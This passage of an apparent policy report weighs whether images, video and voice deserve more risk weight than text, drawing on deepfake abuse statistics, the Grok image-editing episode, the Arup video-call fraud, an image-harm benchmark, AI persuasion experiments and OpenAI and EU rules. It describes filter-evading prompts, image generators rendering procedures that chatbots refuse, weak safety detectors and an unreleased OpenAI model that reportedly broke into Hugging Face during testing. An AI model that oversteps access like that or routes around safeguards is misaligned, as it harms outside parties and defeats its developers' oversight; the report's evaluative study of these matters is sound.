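If certainty causes the sharing, more convincing generators would help fakes spread, because more viewers would feel sure that the footage was real. Xue and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, and that asking people to judge each video's origin may have made them consider origin more when deciding whether to share than they would in everyday life. The study also had no text version, and readers can be just as wrongly certain about a sentence, so the finding doesn't show how much more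 or less video spreads than text.

### How small differences compound

A slight increase in willingness to share can have a large effect on a post's total reach, because new viewers share it too. Suppose that each person who sees the ministry video leads, on average, to *R* further people seeing it. If one viewer in 200 shares the video and each share reaches 100 new people, *R* is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5. The first viewer leads to *R* more, they lead to *R*² more, and so on. As long as *R* is below 1, the total is:

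1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

This is the reach per seed, where a seed is someone who sees the original post directly. If video makes people 10% more likely to share, *R* rises by 10%, but the effect on reach depends on the starting value of *R*.

| *R* | Reach per seed | Reach after a 10% rise in *R* | Increase in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 11% |
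| 0.8 | 5.00 | 8.33 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 100 | 900% |

For most content, *R* is probably near the top of this table. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) traced about a billion cases in which someone introduced a news story, video, image or petition to Twitter in 2011 and 2012. Including reposts, there were about 1.2 billion posts, or 1.2 per introduction. Applying the same formula to posts instead of views gives an *R* of roughly 0.17. At that level, a 10% rise in *R* adds only 2% to total posts. The *R* of 0.17 is an average that mostly reflects posts with few or no reposts, and a rare hit may have a much higher *R*.

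For ordinary posts, compounding does not explain much of the gap between video's tiny effect on sharing intentions and its large advantage in reposts. The average number of reposts is *R* ÷ (1 − *R*). At *R* = 0.8, a rise in *R* of only 7.5% would produce the 54% more reposts that videos got on X, but at *R* = 0.17, it would take a rise of about 41%. Differences in who posts, what they film and what the platform promotes remain the likelier explanation. A count of reposts already includes the compounding, so evaluators who fed the 54% into the formula as a rise in *R* would count the compounding twice.

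Real cascades differ from this model in two ways. Over 99% of those that Goel and colleagues studied were tiny and ended within one generation of sharing, and the popularity of the large ones depended mostly on the size of their biggest single broadcast. So a hoax gains more from one account with a million followers than from a slightly higher *R*. The reported market dip after the fake Pentagon photograph followed a post by one prominent user. If video spreads further, it may be because large accounts prefer to post it, which the formula leaves out.

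Modality may also change the pattern of spread, not just its rate. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) found that cascades of videos, images, news and petitions differed in structure even when they were the same size. True and false news, by contrast, seemed to spread by much the same process and to differ mainly in infectiousness. A single *R* may therefore be fair for comparing true and false news stories but less suitable for comparing a video with a written report.

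### Does demand limit the reach of misinformation?

The communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They said that misinformation was already plentiful and cheap to produce, that most people see little of it because they don't want it, and that those who do want it will accept crude material. If they are right, more fakes or more realistic ones would add little, and the realism of video would be a poor basis for weighing it differently from text.

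There is some evidence from X that realism matters little to sharing. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that AI-made misinformation was rated slightly less believable than other misinformation but still got more reposts. It was also nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment (30% against 17% of posts), as one would expect if people share what amuses them. This support is weak, because a language model gave the believability ratings, the differences in believability were only a few percentage points, and AI-made posts remained more viral after adjusting for topic and sentiment. Shen and colleagues also found that people are less likely to share what they suspect is fake, which counts against the stronger claim that realism does not matter at all.

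The journal trials show that demand for a subject doesn't by itself determine how far an individual post spreads. The same followers received the same article, and its presentation changed retweets almost fourfold. The total amount people consume could still be limited. Someone who stops to look at a visual abstract may scroll past the next post, and if every account used visual abstracts, the advantage could disappear. The researchers didn't measure whether people consumed more overall.

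The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a new video generator will increase the total amount of misinformation people consume, particularly on subjects where a loyal audience already has all the false stories it wants. It is weaker for the ministry explosion hoax. In the first minutes after such a report, many people who never seek out misinformation would look for footage and find nothing genuine, so the supply of fake footage would limit the hoax's reach more than demand would.

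## Which kinds of misuse depend on the modality of the output?

Some kinds of misuse depend almost entirely on how an output looks. Sexual images of real people are the clearest example, followed by forged documents. In weapons and cyber misuse, most of the danger comes from words and code, and pictures add little. In text-only conversations, AI systems have changed people's minds more than expert human persuaders did.

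Asking what harm matched text would do helps to sort these cases. If text would serve the person misusing the model nearly as well, the modality weight should be close to 1. If text would be almost useless to them, evaluators need to examine the image or video closely, though a weight may be a poor way to do that. The experiments on memory, belief and sharing mostly concern false news, so they address this question for only one kind of misuse.

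### Intimate images and child abuse material

Suppose a man wants to humiliate a colleague. A text model could write a sexual story about her, which might hurt her badly, but readers would know it was invented. An image model could produce a realistic nude picture with her face. Her other colleagues may know the picture is fake too, but they would still have seen it, and she would have to keep working with them.

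Non-consensual intimate imagery is a realistic sexual or nude depiction of an identifiable person, made or shared without consent. The depiction itself harms the person, so it matters much less whether viewers believe it. An "AI-generated" label might make an explosion hoax much less effective, but it would leave most of this harm in place. Some further harms, such as losing a job over the picture, do depend on viewers believing it, while blackmail requires only that the victim fears what other people will think.

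The ratio of the picture's harm to the story's means little here. Suppose a panel scores the harm of the picture at 90 out of 100. The modality weight is 9 if the panel gives the story 10 and 45 if it gives the story 2, though the picture is equally harmful in both cases. An evaluator would do better to measure how often a model produces such images and set a limit on that. Neither such a limit nor an outright ban, like the EU's on AI systems that make such imagery, requires a comparison with text.

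Text can still do serious harm in this area. A chatbot could help an adult win a child's trust, or write threats to someone whose pictures he already has. These acts differ from making a picture, and evaluators should test for them separately.

#### The growth of AI-made abuse material

In a single year, video went from a rarity to a large share of the AI-generated child sexual abuse material that analysts find. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that analysts at its hotline, the largest in Europe for such material, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before.

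The 14% rise implies a total of about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images. Subtracting the videos from the 2025 total leaves about 4,600 stills, so stills fell by roughly a third while videos increased more than 260-fold.

The fall in still images did not last. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*, its analysts found more AI-made images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey, in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, puts the numbers at 6,310 and 4,512, which makes the 2026 rate nearly three times the 2025 average. (The 4,512 is slightly below the result of the subtraction, so the two counts may not cover exactly the same material.)

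About 65% of the AI-generated child sexual abuse videos from 2025 fell into the most severe category in UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. The Internet Watch Foundation concludes that people are using AI to create more violent material. Both groups are videos, so the comparison can't show that video is worse than text or stills, but it is relevant to how much risk AI adds. A generator lets offenders depict things they have no footage of, and the foundation's analysts have seen offenders look forward to making whole films without any editing skill.

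All these figures are counts of what analysts found, which depends partly on where they looked. They are also not counts of victims, because some creators generate large sets of images of the same child, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

Children themselves are also reporting more fake sexual images. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* describes a service that lets British children report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

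### The Grok image-editing episode

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X made sexualised pictures of real people on a very large scale with its chatbot, Grok. The most detailed official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports on an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law.

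On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI, which develops Grok, rolled out an "Edit Image" button for pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. Users soon found harmless-sounding requests that got past the filters. By 28 December, Grok's public account had apologised for a sexualised image of two young girls, and the companies had begun to investigate. xAI blocked such requests to the public account on 8 January and extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January.

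The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports put the figure at 1.8 million for the same period. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the number but noted that the companies did not deny that such images were present. X said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. That figure is hard to compare with the worldwide estimates because it covers only posts that users in one country reported and X judged to be abusive.

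The Commissioner found that the companies had broken the law because they had not obtained valid consent from the people depicted and no reasonable person would consider the practice appropriate. The companies disagreed, arguing that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. They also said they were taking all reasonable steps to prevent abuse. In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, listed the investigation as still open on 14 October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting.

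Before the episode, xAI noted in its privacy assessment that people might use the model to create realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But it treated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk, given the safeguards, and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them.

xAI also did no separate assessment of Grok's public account, because the account only gave people another way to reach existing features. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed with that decision. An image from the standalone app reached other people only if the user shared it, whereas the public account posted its images in a thread where anyone could see them, including the person depicted. The same picture therefore did more harm through one channel than through another, and no weight based on modality alone would capture the difference.

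Convincingly altering a stranger's photograph to make it sexual used to take some skill, but Grok let X's users do it with a short request. Text with the same sexual content would have added little to what they could already do, since anyone can type a sexual comment under a photograph.

### Impersonation and fraud

Fraud often has to get past a check. An employee who receives an email that seems to be from the boss, asking for a large transfer, may want to see or hear the boss before paying. A cloned voice or face might pass that check, which a written message can't do.

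The best-known case involves Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024 Hong Kong police said that a finance employee in the city had received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but his doubts went away when he joined a video call in which the CFO and several colleagues seemed to be present. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office. Everyone else on the call was fake, and the police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from existing recordings.

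Few real crimes come this close to a matched comparison. The same man received the same sort of request in writing and then on video, and only the video persuaded him. It is still far from an experiment, because the message had prepared him for the call, and the apparent presence of several colleagues may have mattered as much as the moving pictures. The case is also famous because the fraud succeeded, and nobody knows how many similar calls have failed.

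Text-only fraud is also very profitable. The FBI recorded about $2.9 billion in losses in 2023 from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier, mostly by email. A well-written message can evidently pass every check at many organisations.

The right weight for impersonation therefore depends on how victims check payment requests. Suppose fraudsters posing as executives ask 100 firms for money. Twenty firms pay on a written request alone, 50 insist on a video call but accept one that the requester sets up, and 30 phone the executive on a number they already have. The fraudsters would defraud 20 firms with text and 70 with a convincing video fake, so video would get 3.5 times the weight of text. If the 50 firms that rely on video calls started phoning the executive too, the fraudsters would defraud only 20 firms with either method, and video and text would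 get equal weight even though the model hadn't changed.

Audio may be enough for many of these frauds, since people often confirm requests by phone. CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* quotes the security company Doppel's figure that fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake. Security companies have an interest in alarming figures, and this one looks low compared with the experiment by Ivory and colleagues, in which listeners caught 51% of cloned voices. Even so, those listeners did little better than guessing. An evaluator who gave extra weight only to images and video would miss voice fraud.

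### Forged documents

Document forgery similarly depends on modality. A landlord who asks for proof of income will not accept a sentence saying that the applicant earns enough, but may accept a picture of a payslip. Whether the forgery works depends on whether the landlord rings the employer to check.

The benchmark FVH-Bench gives a more detailed picture of what image generators can do here. Zhu and colleagues sorted its 669 requests by the harmful function that the image would serve:

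- helping someone carry out a harmful action
- fabricating evidence, such as records or credentials
- imitating a digital interface, such as a login screen
- borrowing the look of an official or professional authority
- packaging harmful content to make it persuasive.

Fabricated evidence was one of the functions where images had the largest advantage over text. Yet it got the lowest average score of the five functions, 3.57 out of 5, when three AI models rated how well images from all 11 generators would serve their harmful purpose. Persuasive packaging got the highest, 4.09.

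These results are compatible because, if plain text is nearly useless to a forger, even a mediocre forgery is a big improvement. A weight based on the ratio to text would therefore be highest for forgery, the function whose images were least usable. For forged documents, as for intimate images, it makes more sense to measure the danger of the visual output directly.

A model that only produces text can also help with forgery. It can write code that a browser displays as a receipt or a login page, so the victim sees a picture even though the model generated only text. Evaluators therefore have to consider the form the output takes when it reaches the victim as well as the form the model produces.

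### Weapons and cyberattacks

The substitution question has a different answer for weapons, because someone trying to build one needs correct information, help with mistakes and advice on what to do next, all of which a model can give in writing. Uplift studies in this area therefore usually test text assistance. The case for text is even stronger for cyberattacks, because a computer can't run a photograph of code. Attackers often also trick an employee into giving up a password, but evaluators can treat that step as impersonation.

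A diagram can still show how parts fit together more clearly than a paragraph, and may help someone who reads the language poorly. Holding the generator and the request constant, Zhu and colleagues tested which features of an image went with higher scores for harmful usefulness. For images meant to help someone carry out a harmful action, structure and layout had a correlation of 0.50 with usefulness. This suggests that such images help mainly by organising information.

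Much of the information in an image may be text. Across all five functions, the quality of the text and data inside the image correlated most strongly (0.44) with how fully the image served its harmful purpose. In a labelled poster of a dangerous procedure, for example, much of the danger comes from the labels.

Image generators could offer a way around the safeguards on text, since they may draw and label a procedure that a chatbot would refuse to explain. Of the 11 generators tested in the benchmark, GPT Image 2 refused the most requests, but still only 36 of 669. Wan 2.7 Image refused the fewest, at three. The requests cover many kinds of harm, from fraud to self-harm, so these counts don't show how often the generators refuse requests about weapons.

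Filters that inspect finished images did not make up for this. Zhu and colleagues tested five existing safety detectors on 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful. Given only the image, the detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of them. One detector, Llama Guard 4, caught 14.6% from the image alone but 43% when it was also given the user's request, so much of the evidence of harm was in the request. A new method that checks separately for harmful content, actual harm and visual support for that harm caught 80.4% with one underlying model and 90.8% with another. Neither version wrongly flagged any of 200 harmless images.

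A developer may have blocked a model from writing weapons instructions as text but not from rendering them in an image, such as a poster. This is a good reason to test image generators for weapons-related misuse, but it doesn't justify giving images a higher weight. A poster and a paragraph that contain the same instructions should have roughly the same risk score.

The three AI judges' scores for FVH-Bench correlated closely with human ratings on a sample of 300 images (0.89 to 0.94), but nobody tested whether the procedures worked. A clear, attractive diagram could score well even if an error in its third step would make the procedure fail. This limitation matters less for a fake payslip, which only has to look real, than for instructions that have to be accurate.

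More capable generators also produced more harmful images. How faithfully a generator followed requests had a correlation of 0.96 with how fully its images achieved the harmful aim. This is partly because every request was for something harmful, so a generator that followed instructions better was bound to do better at producing harm. The correlation can't show that the best generators give anyone real help with a weapon.

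### Manipulation through conversation

A chatbot can ask someone why they oppose a policy, answer the reason they give, and do the same for thousands of other people at little cost, whereas a fixed video makes the same case to everyone who watches it. The threat from such tailored persuasion usually comes through text, so it makes little sense to ask what text could do in place of an image.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

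The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for everyone except the random members of the public. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
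| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased donations by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

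#### The source of AI's advantage

AI seems to have won largely by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

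The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of *accurate* claims explained 75%, and people were poor at noticing which claims were false. So a developer can't count on listeners to reject a persuasive chatbot's falsehoods.

The experiments do not show how much of the effect came from adapting to the listener, because the human persuaders could also adapt and no group read only a fixed text. An earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), compared conversations with a static message of about 200 words and found the conversations roughly 40–50% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to people's personal details added little. Conversations may persuade more because the AI can respond to objections, or just because they contain more material.

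#### How long the effects lasted

Most of the change in opinion faded. Among people who replied to a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 points, the last of which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

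The decay matters less for misuses that need only a brief effect. A fraudster needs the victim to stay convinced only until the payment goes through, and a campaign could hold its conversations in the last week before a vote. For a slow change in public opinion, 1.9 points is the more relevant figure, unless repeated conversations sustain the effect, which these experiments did not test.

#### Would a voice be more persuasive?

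A voice might build more trust than text, but it would also remove part of AI's advantage, because AI and humans would speak at similar speeds. At an ordinary rate of about 150 words a minute, an AI would need roughly two minutes to say the 294 words it can write almost instantly. Human experts would gain a lot from speaking, since the debaters typed only about 34 words a minute.

The direct evidence is thin and fairly old. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test with more than 3,800 Americans in which conversations with the voice model shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with humans. Recorded clips of the AI's voice had 78% of the effect of human recordings. Models have improved much since, so these figures probably understate what a current voice model could do. Warmth may also add less than one might expect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*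 cites a large study in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

#### Conversation against video

In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, political video advertisements moved attitudes by about 0.15 SD in total. The AI text's 13-point effect would be more than three times as large, at 0.5 SD, if answers on the 100-point scale had an SD of about 26 points. That SD is plausible but was not reported. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments differed in country, subject and method. Still, an evaluator who scored every video as more persuasive than any text would probably be wrong to rank these advertisements above the AI text.

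A video advertisement changes each viewer's opinion less than a chatbot conversation does, but it can make up for this by reaching more people. On the same rough figures, 33,000 people watching an advertisement would produce about as much total change in opinion as 10,000 conversations. A popular clip can reach 33,000 viewers within an hour, whereas 10,000 people would each have to be willing to talk to the chatbot for about 14 minutes.

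## How developers and regulators treat modality now

Developers and lawmakers already treat images and video differently from text, but mostly through content rules, labels and bans. The thresholds for releasing a model mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves or escape control, whatever form the output takes. OpenAI came closest to weighting outputs by modality when it said its rules were stricter for video than for still images, but it gave no number.

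### How OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold

OpenAI sets its release thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, covered four kinds of risk that OpenAI tracked: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Each had a scale from "low" to "critical".

Of the four risks OpenAI considered, persuasion was the only one where a video generator was an obvious concern. In its 2024 document on Sora, OpenAI reasoned that the other three come from models that work with computer systems, scientific knowledge or autonomous decisions, and Sora did not do this. To reduce the persuasion risk, it tried to stop Sora from depicting well-known public figures and added metadata, watermarks and fingerprints that identify a clip as AI-made. It argued that knowing whether a video is real may be key to how persuasive it is. Clark and Lewandowsky's later experiments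 suggest that warning viewers works only in part, since a specific warning removed about half of a deepfake's influence. Paying users could also download Sora videos without the visible watermark, although the metadata remained.

In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk must meet five criteria:

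- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once the process has begun.

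OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria. It cited its definition of severe harm, so severity seems to have been the main obstacle.

Modality matters most for the "net new" criterion. A sentence reporting an explosion at a ministry fails it, while a convincing film of the explosion might pass. But the film would have trouble meeting the severity criterion. Even the 2013 hoax about the White House, which erased an estimated $136.5 billion from the S&P 500, fell short of the "hundreds of billions" threshold, and that loss was temporary.

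Sexual images of real people are more plausibly net new, and victims can rarely get every copy removed. They would meet the severity criterion only if the harm they cause counted as "grave injury" to thousands of people, and the framework does not specify whether psychological harm qualifies.

OpenAI also keeps a list of "research categories" for risks that do not yet qualify for tracking, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. Persuasion is not on that list either. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, including by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, who suggested that the company might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

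OpenAI's framework applies to a release only if the model has a plausible chance of reaching one of the thresholds. A model that only makes video is unlikely to automate cyberattacks or AI research, so once OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, it had little reason to test video generators under it.

### What OpenAI measured for Sora 2

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published five months later, has no section on the Preparedness Framework. It reports how often the product's filters caught forbidden videos and how often they wrongly blocked harmless ones. To measure this, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts designed to get past its rules and ran them through a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

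| Type of content | Forbidden videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

Persuasion appears again in this table, but as a type of forbidden content. About 4.5% of the forbidden political videos got past the filters. That figure measures how well the filters recognise such videos, not how persuasive the videos are.

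The filters let through about 4.0% of sexual videos without a real person's likeness, but only 1.6% of those with one. They also wrongly blocked fewer harmless videos when a likeness was involved, whereas a stricter filter would normally block more. The filters therefore seem to have been more accurate on videos with a likeness, although the prompts may have differed in difficulty.

No filter of this kind can reliably catch a hoax. In the first Sora document, OpenAI gave the example of a protest scene, where the same footage is legitimate in a film but becomes disinformation if someone presents it as a current event. At launch, Sora 2 would not make videos of public figures from a text prompt, and it blocked other real people unless they had agreed through a feature called cameo. These rules make impersonation harder but don't stop fake videos of events such as explosions.

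### Stricter rules for video than for images

In *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026), OpenAI explained that it had tightened its policies for Sora "relative to image generation" because Sora's output was more realistic and had motion and sound. OpenAI could therefore allow a scene as a still image but forbid it as a video.

This adjustment changed what users could make but did not affect whether OpenAI could release the model. OpenAI also compared one visual modality with another and did not say how video compared with text. Detection research supports the reasoning only for good generators, because motion and sound in a poor fake give viewers more flaws to notice.

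Modality was only one of several factors that made Sora's rules stricter. Videos made from an uploaded photograph of a person had tighter limits than videos of people who had given Sora their likeness and controlled its use. Photographs of children and young-looking people had tighter limits still. The first version of Sora had already applied stricter filters to uploaded images than to text prompts. This makes sense because a user can rarely describe a colleague's face well enough for a generator to reproduce it, but can easily upload a photograph that shows it.

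This statement is OpenAI's clearest account of treating video more strictly, but it concerns the Sora product, which closed 34 days later, on 26 April 2026.

### Manipulation without a threshold

A month later, new laws brought manipulation back into OpenAI's safety policies. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with legal requirements. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control over AI and "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference, in any modality.

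The category of harmful manipulation comes from the EU's Code of Practice, which asks developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess it as a systemic risk, alongside the other three categories. Developers can follow the code to show that they meet their duties under EU law.

OpenAI's framework sets no capability tiers for harmful manipulation, though it sets three for each of its other three categories. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. It argues that many of these risks, including influence operations, are best addressed by monitoring how people use a model after release rather than by testing it beforehand.

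There is a good case for monitoring, because an influence operation depends on networks of accounts and repeated posting, which a developer can't see by testing the model alone. The protest video presents the same problem on a smaller scale, since its harm depends on the caption someone later gives it.

But a company can monitor only the models it runs itself. Once people can download a generator, as they can with LTX 2.3, the developer can no longer see what they make. Monitoring may also come too late for a hoax that does its damage within minutes. Persuasion can also be tested before release, as the experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations about British policy and charity donations show, but it is hard to decide how much persuasion is too much.

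OpenAI's tiers for weapons, by contrast, do not depend on modality. A model reaches the second tier if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A labelled diagram or a narrated video would count the same as a written answer.

These policies are still changing, mainly because of cyber risks. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, seemed close to the framework's highest cyber threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for each stage from research to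 public release, including isolated test environments, monitoring and protection against misuse.

#### Other developers

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold for models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. The threshold concerns changes that occur as people interact with the model. This fits a chatbot conversation well but a fabricated video poorly, because the video's viewers never interact with the model that made it.

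Meta's framework of February 2025 set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. xAI's framework of August 2025 focused on loss of control and on malicious uses such as weapons and cyberattacks. Neither had a threshold for realistic images or video of real people, so nothing in xAI's framework would have stopped the company from adding the image-editing button to Grok four months later.

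### Modality in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act refers to modality in two relevant places, one on which models face the strictest duties and the other on labels.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate other models using the seven criteria in an annex, *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. The fourth criterion covers a model's input and output modalities and the "thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

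A separate threshold for video would presumably let the Commission compare a video generator with other video generators. Without one, a leading video generator that took less computing power to train than a large language model might never be designated. The annex does not set any of these thresholds or rank one modality above another. Reaching a threshold would not block a release, because designation only brings extra duties. To be designated, a model must be general-purpose, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and this may exclude some specialised generators.

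The annex has two separate criteria for reach, the number of registered business users in the EU and the number of registered end users. A video generator with few users could therefore score high on capability and low on reach, and an evaluator could see which of the two accounted for its risk.

Labelling rules distinguish more clearly between text and other modalities. The *EU AI Act* (2024) defines a "deep fake" as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. This is broader than the usual meaning, which requires a real person. It would cover a fabricated film of a real ministry exploding, but not a written report of the same explosion.

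Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that it is artificial. AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest needs a similar disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Deep fakes have no such exception, so a news site that published both versions of the false explosion after an editor had checked them would have to label the film but not the article.

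Developers have a separate duty to mark AI output so that machines can detect it, and this covers text as well as images, audio and video. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

### The EU ban on systems that make intimate images

The EU has gone further than labels for sexual images of real people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bans certain AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

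The first part covers realistic images, video, audio "or similar material" that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The list does not mention text. "Similar material" is open to some interpretation, but the regulation defines realism as a credible depiction of someone's face, voice or body, which a written story could hardly provide.

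#### The realism test

The ban covers images in which the person looks realistic, even if the scene does not. A lifelike nude of a real woman standing on the moon would be banned, although nobody would think she had been there. The body need not match her real one, but the ban excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

The test therefore does not depend on whether viewers believe the picture is real, and labelling it as AI-generated would not make it lawful. This test fits the harm better than a test of deception would.

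An edit to an existing intimate picture counts only if it exposes more of the person or changes the nature of the sexual activity, so brightening the picture or replacing its background does not count.

#### The safeguards condition

A company breaks the law by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make the banned material, such as a "nudification" app. It also breaks the law by offering a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes.

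The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that the company has seen or that people have reported, and a company that fails at either can be in breach. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to complaints. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance that someone makes it.

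This works much like a release threshold, because a company must either add safeguards or keep the system off the EU market. Unlike OpenAI's framework, it does not require anyone to show that thousands of people could be gravely injured. But the regulation sets no maximum failure rate. If a filter stops 98.4% of forbidden sexual videos, as Sora 2's did for those with a person's likeness, a regulator would still have to judge whether the other 1.6% is acceptable. The answer might depend on whether the service has a thousand users or a hundred million.

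Using a system to make the banned material is also illegal. But the AI Act's rules for users do not cover personal, non-professional activity, so a man who used a system at home to make a nude picture of a colleague would be liable under other laws, such as criminal law.

#### The exemption for evaluators

This ban creates a practical problem for evaluators, because the most direct way to test whether a system makes illegal material is to try to make some. For child sexual abuse material, the regulation permits legitimate compliance testing, but only where national law provides a "without right" defence, which protects people who have a lawful reason for their actions. Evaluators might therefore be protected in some EU countries but not others.

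There is no matching exemption for intimate images of adults. Evaluators can avoid most of the difficulty by using invented faces or photographs of adults who have explicitly consented to the test. Tests with invented faces are less informative, though, if a system's safeguards treat photographs of real people differently.

The AI Act also does not apply to testing before a system goes on the market, so the exemption matters mainly for systems already available, such as those an outside researcher might examine after a scandal. Criminal law still applies to tests at any stage.

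### Catastrophic harm in California and New York

US state laws on the most advanced models set a much higher threshold for harm than the EU ban does. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with it sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The law counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

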